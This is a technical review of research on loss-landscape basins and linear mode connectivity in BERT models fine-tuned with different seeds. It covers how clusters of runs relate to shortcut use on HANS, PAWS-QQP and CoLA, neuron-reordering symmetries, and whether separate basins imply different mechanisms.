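All but one of the other ways of measuring separation gave weaker clusters. Using barrier height instead of the convexity gap weakened the correlation with HANS-LO accuracy to −0.49. Juneja and colleagues report the same correlation for the area under the curve, with much less distinct blocks in the heatmap.

The exception was Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two runs' weights. It requires no loss measurements, yet it separated the runs about as strongly as the convexity gap and also predicted their HANS-LO accuracy. If the loss between two runs depends only on how far apart they are, the convexity gap just measures distance with more computation, which would weaken the evidence for separate basins.

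Juneja and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which all the runs lie around the edge of one round hill. Every line across the hill then has nearly the same profile, but longer lines cross higher ground. Neighbouring runs would have small gaps and runs on opposite sides would have large ones, even though there were no separate basins.

To test this idea, they plotted distance against convexity gap for all pairs and fitted one straight line to pairs within a cluster and another to pairs from different clusters. Distance increased faster with the gap for pairs within a cluster than for pairs from different clusters. They concluded that lying in the same basin may affect distance differently from lying in separate ones, although the plot had no sharp division between the two kinds of pair.

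This test is weaker than it looks, because a single curved relationship between distance and gap could produce the same slopes. Suppose the gap grows with the square of the distance, as it would for a hill with constant curvature. A fixed increase in the gap then requires a larger increase in distance when the gap is small. Since the clusters are based on the gaps, pairs within a cluster mostly have small gaps, and their line would be steeper even if distance alone determined the gap. A better test would compare pairs within a cluster to pairs from different clusters at equal distances. If pairs from different clusters still had larger gaps, the loss surface would provide information that distance does not.

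The objection is weaker against the clusters themselves, because runs spread evenly around a hill would not form distinct groups by distance, and these runs do. It is still uncertain whether the barrier explains the grouping. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that basins might force some runs further apart, and that the distance itself might then be what matters for the strategy.

### Reordered neurons

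A barrier between two runs can also arise simply because their hidden neurons are ordered differently. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the positions of those weights. Interpolation combines weights by position, so it can mix weights from neurons that don't correspond.

Two networks that compute the same function can have a high loss barrier on the straight line between them. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, each of which replaces negative values with zero. The first neuron multiplies x by 1 and has an output weight of 1. The second multiplies x by −1 and has an output weight of −1. The network returns x for every input. A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order also returns x. Averaging the two networks gives 0 for every weight,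 so the midpoint returns 0 for every input.

Ainsworth and colleagues calculate that a simple three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orderings of its neurons. Their method searches for the ordering of one network that brings its weights closest to those of another. Finding the best ordering for all layers together is intractable, so the method adjusts one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until no adjustment brings the weights closer. After this matching, many pairs of image classifiers trained from different starting weights had little or no barrier between them. Ainsworth and colleagues argued that the loss surfaces of such networks often contain nearly a single basin once reordering is accounted for.

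Juneja and colleagues applied these methods to the neurons within each of BERT's attention heads, the parallel units with which a layer compares words. The best match they found left every neuron in its original position. They conclude that their basins are probably separate even after reordering, but note that they may have missed some permutations.

The method looks for the ordering that gives the smallest distance between weights, but a different ordering could give a lower barrier. It also starts from the existing order, so it may stop there even if a better one exists. Sharma and colleagues do not treat a failed search for a suitable reordering as evidence for or against a connection. BERT allows reorderings beyond those within a head. Verma and Elbayad list reorderings of whole attention heads, of the neurons in each feed-forward layer, and of the 768 values that pass from layer to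 layer, which must keep the same order throughout the model.

Their experiments also show that the search for a matching can be unreliable. For BERTs with different pretraining seeds, matching substantially lowered the barrier on the original masked-word task. After fine-tuning, it lowered the barrier on six of eight tasks, but on MNLI it raised the barrier from 0.61 to 0.72.

Rotations, like permutations, can leave a transformer's output unchanged. Attention compares two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, so rotating both lists in the same way doesn't change the result. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for a wider class of these symmetries and found lines with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 language models. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and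 Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), the barrier after matching stayed low for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B.

A barrier caused only by the order of the neurons is less likely in the 100 BERT runs than in any of these experiments. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so each neuron began in the same position with the same role, and fine-tuning would have had to swap the roles of whole neurons to create such a barrier. Reordering also cannot explain why the runs behave differently, because a reordered copy of a network gives the same output on every input. Two runs that score 5 and 55 percent on HANS-LO must therefore compute different functions.

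## Which clusters appear and which strategies they match

Juneja and colleagues grouped runs by the convexity gap, the largest barrier in the loss on the straight line between two runs' weights, which requires no diagnostic set. They did this for MNLI, for recognising duplicate questions, and for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, then checked whether runs in the same group generalize alike. The match is clearest on MNLI, but even there the grouping accounts for less than a third of the variation between runs.

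### Twelve MNLI runs out of a hundred

Juneja and colleagues began with the five runs with the highest HANS-LO accuracy and the five with the lowest. Two runs from the same group had no barrier in MNLI loss between them. A line from a run in one group to a run in the other usually crossed a barrier, where MNLI accuracy also dropped.

Along the line between two of the worst runs, the loss on HANS-LO fell well below its value for either run. But the lower loss did not consistently bring higher accuracy. Mixing two models can make wrong answers less confident, which lowers the loss without changing the answers.

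Clustering all 100 runs by convexity gap gave a group of 12, which Juneja and colleagues call syntax-unaware, and a group of 88, which they call syntax-aware. Here they are the *lexical cluster* and the *syntactic cluster*. Mean HANS-LO accuracy was 9.6 percent in the lexical cluster (standard deviation 3.3 points) and 30.1 percent in the syntactic cluster (standard deviation 11.0 points). Every lexical run scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the syntactic mean, so the best of the twelve scored about 16 percent.

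Runs in the lexical cluster therefore tend to score low, but a low score is not enough to place a run in that cluster. If the scores in the syntactic cluster follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its 88 runs also score below 16 percent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes splitting the runs by HANS-LO accuracy as "essentially equivalent" to splitting them by connectivity. That is too strong, because a cut-off that included all twelve lexical runs would probably include nearly as many syntactic ones.

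### Shortcuts in the syntactic cluster

The "syntactic" cluster is only relatively syntactic. Its mean accuracy of 30.1 percent is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two labels, so the average run still answers "entailment" on most pairs where word overlap is misleading.

The syntactic cluster also has its own shortcut, the constituent heuristic. Juneja and colleagues found that the runs with high accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs tended to belong to the lexical cluster. A model needs some grasp of clauses to use the constituent heuristic, so they conjecture that these runs avoid it because they failed to learn syntax, not because they found a better strategy.

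One problem with this reading is that every constituent pair also has complete word overlap, so a model that strictly followed the lexical-overlap heuristic would get all the non-entailed ones wrong. The lexical runs must be getting some of them right for another reason. They may react to single words such as "if", "unless" or "or" that occur in the premise but not in the hypothesis, much as a model can learn to answer "contradiction" when a negation disappears. A bag-of-words model can use such cues without any syntax. Juneja and colleagues did not test this.

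The lexical runs' advantage is also small in absolute terms, because both clusters classify only around 10 to 20 percent of the non-entailed constituent pairs correctly. Some of it may reflect a general tendency to answer "entailment" less often. Across the 100 runs, accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs has a correlation of −0.46 with accuracy on the entailed ones, so runs that do better on one kind tend to do worse on the other. But answering "entailment" less often would by itself also raise accuracy on HANS-LO, where the lexical runs do much worse.

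Juneja and colleagues considered whether the clusters differ in sensitivity to word order rather than syntax. The subsequence heuristic can test this because applying it requires word order but no syntax. Runs with low accuracy on the subsequence pairs did tend to fall in the lexical cluster, but the heatmap blocks were less distinct than for the other two heuristics. Juneja and colleagues therefore prefer the syntactic explanation.

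### How much the clusters explain

The published cluster sizes, means and standard deviations are enough to calculate how much of the variation in HANS-LO accuracy lies between the two clusters. The calculation is not in the paper. With shares of 0.88 and 0.12, the variance between the clusters is

0.88 × 0.12 × (0.301 − 0.096)² ≈ 0.0044,

and the average variance inside them is

0.88 × 0.110² + 0.12 × 0.033² ≈ 0.0108.

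The total variance is 0.0152. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 12.3 points, which agrees with the 12 points McCoy and colleagues reported for the same runs. Cluster membership accounts for 0.0044 of the variance, or about 29 percent.

Almost all of the remaining 71 percent lies inside the syntactic cluster. Removing the twelve lexical runs would lower the standard deviation only from 12.3 points to 11.0. The syntactic cluster includes the best run, at 55 percent, as well as runs that do little better than the lexical ones.

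A run's exact position is more informative than its cluster membership, which is only a yes-or-no label. Juneja and colleagues note that syntactic runs close to the boundary behave a little more like lexical ones. The position score, which compares a run's distances from the two cluster centres, explains about 45 percent of the variance in HANS-LO accuracy. The table gives the absolute correlation between HANS-LO accuracy and several such scores, each using a different measure of the separation between runs. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained.

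| Predictor of HANS-LO accuracy | Correlation (size) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Position, from convexity gaps in training loss | 0.70 | 48% |
| Position, from convexity gaps in validation loss | 0.67 | 45% |
| Position, from area under the loss curve | 0.67 | 45% |
| Position, from Euclidean distance | 0.60 | 36% |
| Position, from barrier height | 0.50 | 25% |
| Sharpness of the minimum | 0.24 | 6% |

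More than half of the variance remains unexplained on every measure, so two runs can be close together in the loss landscape and still differ considerably on HANS.

### Duplicate questions

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, each labeled as duplicates or not. Pairs that share many words are usually duplicates, so word overlap is a useful shortcut here too. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, has 677 pairs with high overlap. Its designers swapped words within questions to create pairs whose meanings may differ, as in the invented pair "Can a bad teacher ruin a good student?" and "Can a good teacher ruin a bad student?" BERT's accuracy is about 91.3 percent on QQP but only 32.2 percent on PAWS-QQP, according to *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019).

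Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on QQP and again found distinct clusters. They compared the clusters by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted duplicates that are real) with recall (the share of real duplicates that the model finds). On PAWS-QQP, the mean F1 was 0.436 in the larger cluster and 0.424 in the smaller one. On ordinary QQP, the means were 0.879 and 0.872.

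The clusters separate more sharply on the ordinary test, QQP, than on the diagnostic one, PAWS-QQP. On QQP, every run in the smaller cluster scored below the larger cluster's mean by at least five of the larger cluster's standard deviations. On PAWS-QQP, the best run in the smaller cluster was only 0.6 standard deviations below. The position score correlates at 0.86 with QQP F1 and at 0.64 with PAWS-QQP F1.

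The PAWS-QQP scores are also hard to interpret. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, trained a bag-of-words model on QQP and tested it on PAWS-QQP, where it got an F1 of 0.440 and an accuracy of 28.2 percent. If 191 of the 677 pairs are duplicates, a model that always answers "duplicate" would get exactly the same scores. Both cluster means are slightly below what that model would get.

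A higher F1 on this set doesn't imply less reliance on word overlap. The BERT that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned had an F1 of 0.427 and an accuracy of 32.9 percent. These figures imply that it rejected 54 of the 486 non-duplicates and missed 22 of the 191 duplicates. It detected some of the scrambled pairs but still got a lower F1 than the bag-of-words model, which detected none. The larger cluster's lead of 0.012 could mean that its runs understand word order better, or that they answer "duplicate" more often. Accuracy on the non-duplicate pairs alone, the counterpart of HANS-LO accuracy, would distinguish these explanations.

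Juneja and colleagues also concede that the heuristic PAWS-QQP tests may not be the right description of how the QQP clusters differ. Grouping the QQP runs by Euclidean distance gave a higher correlation with PAWS-QQP performance (0.85) than grouping them by convexity gap (0.64), so on this task the loss barriers add no predictive power beyond distance. The QQP results are good evidence that fine-tuning produces separate clusters, but weak evidence that the clusters use different strategies.

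### Grammaticality

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains sentences from the linguistics literature labelled acceptable, such as "Betsy buttered the toast", or unacceptable, such as "Betsy buttered at the toast". The in-distribution test sentences come from the same papers as the training sentences. The out-of-distribution test sentences come from other papers, so a model may have to recognise violations of rules it did not meet in training. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for a model that always gives the same label.

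Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 copies of BERT on CoLA and found almost no barriers between them. One run accounted for all the large convexity gaps, and clustering put it in a group by itself. It scored 0.576 on the out-of-distribution set, the highest of any run and 2.6 standard deviations above the mean of 0.537. On MNLI, by contrast, the small cluster contains poor generalizers.

The outlier is not a failed run of the kind Mosbach and colleagues studied, since it scored 0.600 on the in-distribution set and the others averaged 0.601. Juneja and colleagues put this gap at 0.6 standard deviations in their text but 0.06 in their table. The table is right, because 0.001 divided by the standard deviation of 0.017 is 0.06. The correction supports their argument, since it means the outlier's in-distribution score was almost exactly average.

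Even if a run's place in the loss landscape had nothing to do with generalization, the outlier would have had a 1 in 48 chance of being the best run. Its result is suggestive, but a single run cannot establish a pattern. Juneja and colleagues say that chance probably decides whether a set of runs this size contains an outlier. They switched to a different training script for CoLA because its default settings produced more pronounced barriers than the script they had used for the other tasks, so the experiment gives no neutral estimate of how often outliers occur. The new script also kept the classifier head's starting weights fixed, so only the order of the training examples varied.

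### General model quality

Models that do better on in-distribution tests usually also do better on out-of-distribution ones, so the lexical runs might just be slightly less accurate on every test. If so, we wouldn't need different strategies to explain their HANS-LO scores. The table compares the clusters on both kinds of test, with gaps in units of the larger cluster's standard deviation. A negative gap means the smaller cluster did better.

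| Test set | Mean, larger cluster | Mean, smaller cluster | SD, larger cluster | SD, smaller cluster | Gap between means | Gap from larger cluster's mean to best run in smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| HANS-LO (accuracy) | 0.301 | 0.096 | 0.110 | 0.033 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| QQP (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
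| PAWS-QQP (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| CoLA, in-distribution | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.017 | none (one run) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CoLA, out-of-distribution | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.015 | none (one run) | −2.60 | −2.60 |

Juneja and colleagues conclude from the last column that cluster membership predicts out-of-distribution behaviour better, because the best lexical run is 1.3 standard deviations below the syntactic mean on HANS-LO and 1.0 below on MNLI. But the gap between the means is larger on MNLI (2.50) than on HANS-LO (1.86). The variance calculation does not support their conclusion either. Membership explains about 40 percent of the variance in MNLI accuracy, although rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 20 to 60 percent. The position score also has a slightly higher correlation with MNLI accuracy (0.74) than with HANS-LO accuracy (0.67).

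The lexical runs are somewhat worse at MNLI, by half a percentage point, or about 49 of the 9,815 development pairs. Complete word overlap probably gives the wrong answer on only six or seven of the 9,815 pairs, so the shortcut that HANS-LO tests cannot produce the whole gap. The lexical runs must also make more mistakes on other kinds of pair.

Still, quality on MNLI does not explain the difference on HANS-LO. The position score has correlations of 0.674 with HANS-LO accuracy and 0.737 with MNLI accuracy, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. From these figures one can calculate the correlation that remains between position and HANS-LO accuracy among runs with the same MNLI accuracy:

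(0.674 − 0.737 × 0.49) / √((1 − 0.737²)(1 − 0.49²)) ≈ 0.53

The opposite calculation holds position fixed and asks whether MNLI accuracy still predicts HANS-LO accuracy:

(0.49 − 0.674 × 0.737) / √((1 − 0.674²)(1 − 0.737²)) ≈ −0.01

Position therefore still predicts HANS-LO accuracy when MNLI accuracy is held constant, but MNLI accuracy doesn't improve the prediction once position is known. With 100 runs, each estimate is uncertain by roughly 0.1, which doesn't affect this conclusion.

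The best argument Juneja and colleagues give that the lexical runs are not simply worse models comes from the constituent pairs. Accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs falls as MNLI accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.33. Worse models should do worse on these pairs as well, but the lexical runs tend to do better.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) also found, on a different task, that in-distribution performance can hide differences in generalization. It fine-tuned 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The runs that never generalized fitted the in-distribution data as well as the ones that did, so poor generalizers are not necessarily poor models overall. However, those differences came from pretraining, while all of the BERT runs started from the same pretrained weights.

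The objection is stronger on QQP. The clusters there are further apart on the ordinary test than on the diagnostic one, and the diagnostic scores do not clearly measure a strategy. The smaller QQP cluster may well consist of slightly worse models. The objection fits CoLA poorly because the outlier is average in-distribution and best out-of-distribution, though the outlier is only one run.

### Sharpness

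The barriers might also arise because the lexical runs sit in narrower dips in the loss than the others. To test this, Juneja and colleagues calculated the sharpness of each run as

100 × (highest nearby loss − loss) / (1 + loss),

where "nearby" allows each weight *w* to move by at most 10⁻⁵ × (|*w*| + 1). The values for the MNLI runs all lie in a narrow range, roughly 2.4 to 3.1. Their correlation with HANS-LO accuracy is 0.24, against 0.67 for the position score.

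Rescaling some of a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its answers, which may be a weakness of this measure. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by using a version of sharpness that lets each weight move in proportion to its size. The paper applies this version to 50 of the same 100 BERT runs and finds no rank correlation above 0.04 between sharpness and test error on MNLI or HANS. In several of its other experiments, on image models, sharper minima tended to have lower out-of-distribution error.

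The connections among the lexical runs are further evidence against the objection. If each run sat in its own narrow dip, there would also be barriers between them. But the worst HANS-LO runs connect well to each other and poorly only to the best ones, so sharpness does not explain the clusters.

### The shared validation set

The labels of the MNLI and QQP test sets are not public, so Juneja and colleagues used the same validation examples to measure the loss along the lines between runs and to compare the runs' ordinary accuracy. They acknowledge that a quirk of those examples could affect both the clusters and the accuracy figures, making them appear more closely related than they are.

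The problem affects the link between clusters and in-distribution accuracy, so the correlations of 0.74 on MNLI and 0.86 on QQP may be too high. It does not affect the link with HANS-LO accuracy in the same way, because HANS was not used in the clustering. When Juneja and colleagues calculated the gaps from MNLI's training loss, without using the validation set, the correlation with HANS-LO accuracy was 0.70, slightly higher than before.

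It is unknown how much the shared examples inflate the in-distribution figures. One could find out without new fine-tuning by clustering the runs on one half of the validation set and measuring their accuracy on the other.

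## Whether a separate basin means a different algorithm

A loss barrier between two runs shows that mixing their weights gives a worse model than either run, but not how either run computes its answers. The two clusters of BERT runs could use different algorithms, or the same algorithm stored in weights that don't mix well. HANS scores are only weak evidence for different algorithms, because most of the variation in HANS-LO accuracy lies inside the larger cluster. A better answer needs a definition of "the same algorithm" that does not depend on the loss surface.

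### Mechanisms as shared invariances

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's mechanism by the input changes that do not affect its predictions. Suppose one image classifier recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass behind them. Replacing the grass with sand does not affect the first classifier but misleads the second.

To make this exact, they assume that a set of independent hidden factors, such as shape and background, generates every input, and that each input corresponds to exactly one setting of the factors. A *unit intervention* changes one factor, leaves the others alone and regenerates the input. A model with weights θ is *invariant* to factor *i* if

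L(θ; D) = average over α of L(θ; D with factor *i* set to α)

Here D is the dataset, α runs over the factor's possible values, and the labels stay the same. Two models are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to exactly the same factors. Testing one factor at a time is enough, because Lubana and colleagues prove that a model invariant to two interventions separately is invariant to both together, and that a model sensitive to either is sensitive to the combination.

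The definition is hard to apply to the BERT runs because nobody has a list of the independent factors that generate English sentences, and HANS covers only a few constructions. The definition also treats similarity as all or nothing, while HANS-LO accuracy varies by degrees.

### Experiments with planted cues

Lubana and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown factors by adding a known one. In each image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they placed a box of 3 × 3 pixels at a position that depended on the class. A network could then classify an image from the box's position alone. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, so networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it had to use the photograph.

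Two tests distinguish these mechanisms. Moving the box to a random position worsens the performance of a network that relies on the box, while replacing the photograph and leaving the box in place does the same to one that relies on the photograph.

The straight line between a network that used the box and one that did not crossed a barrier, even after the researchers reordered neurons to match. A curved path did not cross one. They used a quadratic curve,

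θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two trained networks and θ₁₂ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. They trained θ₁₂ to keep the loss low at random points along the way. But the models on the curve responded differently to the altered images, so the mechanism changed along the path while the loss on the original data stayed low.

In a second experiment, they trained networks on images with the box and then fine-tuned them on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box. Networks trained on data where the box predicted the label perfectly were an exception. They had learned nothing useful about the photographs, so even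 a small learning rate produced a barrier and a different mechanism.

Lubana and colleagues then created barriers on purpose. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, uses 2,500 images without the cue and adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The barrier term picks a random point on the line between the network being fine-tuned and the original network, and pushes the loss at that point towards 1 on images with the cue. The invariance term makes the network's internal summaries of each class similar with and without the cue. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks originally trained with the cue in 60 percent of images. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the colour of the box also carried information about the class.

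| Dataset | Fine-tuning method | No cue | Cue randomised | Photograph randomised, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Without the barrier term | 75.8 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Without the invariance term | 73.4 | 68.8 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary, medium learning rate | 44.4 | 12.8 | 85.3 |
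| CIFAR-100 | Connectivity-based | 42.7 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Without the barrier term | 44.7 | 17.5 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Without the invariance term | 43.2 | 36.5 | 12.5 |

A high score in the last column means that the network still follows the cue. On CIFAR-10, either term alone removes most of the reliance on it. On CIFAR-100, only the barrier term does, which is better evidence that barriers and mechanisms are related. But some of the random points lie close to the new network, so the barrier term also penalises that network directly for doing well on images with the cue. This direct penalty could have changed the mechanism even without a barrier.

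### The conjecture and its converse

From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight line of low loss joins them, even after accounting for symmetries such as reordering neurons. They consider such reorderings the only symmetry likely to matter in practice. This view may be too narrow for transformers, given the wider class of symmetries that Theus and colleagues accounted for.

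Lubana and colleagues say that they prove the conjecture for a simple network, whose output is the average of its hidden neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ max(0, wⱼ·x)

Their theorem concerns two such networks that fit the training data perfectly but rely on features of different complexity, measured by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes. These two networks cannot be linearly connected, however their neurons are reordered.

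Averaging the weights of two networks lowers the output when a neuron is active in one network and inactive in the other. Suppose that, for some input, wⱼ·x is 2 in one network and −2 in the other. The neuron's outputs are 2 and 0, which average to 1, but the averaged weights give wⱼ·x = 0 and an output of 0. No other neuron can compensate, because max(0, ·) never gives more for averaged weights than the average of its separate outputs, so the averaged network's output is too low. Linear connection therefore requires the same neurons to be active for the same inputs, which is impossible for networks that use features of different complexity.

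However, this theorem shows that dissimilar mechanisms imply a barrier, and the conjecture is the converse, that a barrier implies dissimilar mechanisms. Proving the conjecture would require showing that networks with the same invariances can always be joined after their neurons are reordered. Lubana and colleagues argue that networks with matching activation patterns can be joined, but they don't prove that shared invariances produce matching patterns. Their simulations agree with the conjecture, since two networks that had learned the same complex feature from different seeds could be joined once the neurons were matched.

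The converse, that linearly connected models share a mechanism, is not always true, and Lubana and colleagues do not claim it. Their counterexample is a linear model. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data and the label is their common value. A model that outputs x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ both fit the data perfectly, and so does every weighted average of them, so there is no loss barrier on the line between them. Yet randomising x₂ ruins the second model's predictions and does not affect the first's. Lubana and colleagues regard such cases as mainly theoretical for networks trained in the usual way, because training on data with two equally simple features tends to produce a network that uses both.

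For the BERT runs, the barrier between clusters is therefore reasonable evidence, but not proof, that runs in different clusters use different mechanisms. The lack of a barrier within a cluster is weaker evidence that its runs share a mechanism, especially in the syntactic cluster, where HANS-LO accuracy varies so much.

### Stitching and comparing the BERT runs

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues compared the internals of the ten best and ten worst of the 100 BERT runs on HANS-LO. They compared every pair, 45 within each group and 100 between the groups.

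Their first method was *model stitching*, which feeds the output of run A's lower layers into run B's upper layers. If B's upper layers can use that output, the two runs represent the input in compatible ways. Researchers usually train a small connecting layer between the two halves, but Brown and colleagues left it out, reasoning that runs from one pretrained model do not seem to differ by a reordering of neurons.

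The other method, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), does not depend on task performance. It compares the activations that two layers produce for the same inputs:

CKA = ‖A_fg‖² / (‖A_ff‖ ‖A_gg‖)

A_fg is the table of covariances between every feature in layer *f* and every feature in layer *g*, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. If each layer had one feature, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two. With many features, CKA is 1 when one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 when no feature in one is correlated with any feature in the other.

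Both methods place the difference near the top of the network. On MNLI, stitching any two runs together at an early layer barely lowered accuracy. When the stitch came after more than nine of BERT's twelve layers, joining a good HANS-LO run to a bad one lowered accuracy significantly, but joining two good runs or two bad ones still barely lowered it.

CKA on about 1,000 MNLI examples separated the groups at the same depth. According to one sentence in the paper, CKA is higher between the groups than within them, which would mean that runs from different groups are more alike than runs from the same group. This must be a mistake, because the paper's distance measure, which sums dissimilarity over all layers, puts the two groups in separate clusters.

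Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs build generally useful features in their early layers, and that only the last few layers determine whether a run relies on a shortcut or on syntax. But the early layers may agree simply because fine-tuning hardly changes them from the pretrained weights that all the runs share. Knowing which layers differ also doesn't tell us which algorithm either group uses. The upper layers pass on information in incompatible forms, but that could also be true of two models that give the same answers.

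The design also favours a clear result. Brown and colleagues compared the extremes and left out the 80 runs in between, which might vary gradually. They grouped the runs by HANS-LO accuracy, so the bottom ten may include runs from both clusters. The 190 comparisons reuse the same 20 models, so they are not independent, and confidence intervals calculated from them are probably too narrow.

Stitching still adds evidence, because a stitched model has A's weights in its lower layers and B's in its upper layers and so is not on the straight line between A and B. The incompatibility between good and bad runs therefore does not depend on mixing every weight in the same proportion.

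### Curved paths between BERT runs

The main objection to treating clusters as separate basins is that the barrier between them may exist only along a straight line through weight space. Earlier work on image classifiers found that a curved path of low loss usually joins two trained networks, and Juneja and colleagues expected the same for their BERT runs.

They looked for paths between a run with low HANS-LO accuracy and one with high accuracy, using smooth curves and chains of straight segments, and found them easily. The path they plot took six rounds of about 120 training steps with 128 examples each, or about 92,000 examples in total, which is less than a quarter of one pass through MNLI. MNLI loss stayed almost constant along this path, so no barrier in MNLI loss separates the two runs if the path is allowed to bend.

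HANS-LO loss, however, peaked along the same path. On the straight line between such a pair, MNLI loss rises but HANS-LO loss has no matching peak. Juneja and colleagues infer that good runs lie in a large region of constant MNLI loss that also contains many models relying on word overlap, and that training still finds the good ones. The path-finding procedure used only MNLI examples, so it could pass through models that do badly on HANS. The peak in loss may also partly reflect more confidence in wrong answers rather than more wrong answers.

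Behaviour can also change along a straight line between two runs even when there is no loss barrier between them. HANS-LO loss fell between two bad runs, and Juneja and colleagues conclude from this that the basin contains models that generalize better than the ones training found. Between two good runs, HANS-LO loss fell only slightly, but MNLI loss fell more than it did between bad runs.

The fall in loss is weak evidence of better generalization, because accuracy did not consistently rise with it. If the probability a model gives the correct label rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, its loss on that example halves, from about 4.6 to about 2.3, but its answer is still wrong.

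Stronger evidence that one basin can hold varied models comes from image classification. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) finds that an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, performs worse when all its members are restricted to one basin. Distillation, which here means training those members to imitate networks from other basins, recovers part of the difference. Networks in one basin can therefore capture some of what networks in separate basins learn, even if ordinary training does not lead them to it.

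A curved low-loss path between two solutions does not always exist. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs small networks whose zero-loss solutions form separate pieces. Different training algorithms end in different pieces, with a loss barrier between them. The paper also joins independently trained transformers with a path that has one learned bend, which greatly reduces the barrier that remains after aligning the models. Larger networks are easier to join, which is consistent with how quickly Juneja and colleagues found paths between BERT runs.

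### The debate over basins and algorithms

The LessWrong post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* addresses the general question through *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly. The usual picture is that the network settles in a basin for memorisation, then drifts along its floor until it happens to reach a basin for the general solution.

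Researchers who analysed a small network trained on modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) found that the circuits for the general solution began to form almost at the start of training, while memorisation still determined nearly all the answers. The network was improving two algorithms at once during what looked like a descent into one basin. On this view, a visible basin shows only which algorithm currently affects the loss most.

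The strongest version of this argument doesn't involve grokking. Suppose a network contains two complete circuits that share no weights and use entirely different algorithms, and its output is *a* times the answer of one plus 1 − *a* times the answer of the other. If both circuits are correct on the training data, the output stays correct as *a* moves from 1 to 0, which traces a straight line in weight space. The networks at the two ends therefore lie in the same linear basin despite using different algorithms.

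A commenter replied that points in one basin do share one algorithm if a basin is defined strictly enough. Under this definition, two networks are in the same basin only if the network's internal symmetries can transform one into the other, so they must share their intermediate representations as well as their answers. Adding or removing any circuitry then moves the network to a different basin, and the modular-addition network passes through dozens of basins before reaching the general solution.

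The two sides mean different things by "basin". The strict definition guarantees the link between basins and algorithms by making the algorithm part of what defines a basin, so measuring loss cannot confirm the link. Juneja and colleagues define basins by loss along straight lines, and under that definition the parallel circuits are a valid counterexample. The counterexample does not establish whether fine-tuned BERT models contain such circuits. The post is cautious about extending the result from a small network with far more weights than its task needs to large language models.

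Another commenter cited Juneja et al. and Lubana et al. as evidence that, in realistic settings, two models share a basin if and only if they generalize alike. Someone pointed out in reply that both papers support this only for straight-line paths between models, since Lubana et al. had connected dissimilar models with quadratic curves.

Lubana and colleagues offer a proof that some continuous low-loss path joins any two dissimilar models if the network is large enough. In the discussion, a commenter objected that the proof relies on an earlier theorem that assumes a single solution up to reordering, so there would be no dissimilar solutions to join. The commenter later agreed that another cited theorem proves the claim, but only if one layer has two hidden neurons for every training example. For MNLI, that would be about 785,000 neurons, while BERT-base's widest layers have 3,072. The case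 for curved paths between BERT runs therefore rests only on the paths that Juneja and colleagues found.

### Claims that depend on straight lines

The barrier between clusters concerns only the straight lines between models. The average of two runs' weights lies on such a line, so a model halfway between the clusters performs worse on MNLI even if a curved path avoids the barrier. The proposed link between barriers and mechanisms also applies only to straight lines. If curved paths join nearly all models, similar or not, finding one does not show whether two models compute their answers in the same way. The differences in HANS scores and in the upper layers hold either way, because neither measurement involves a path.

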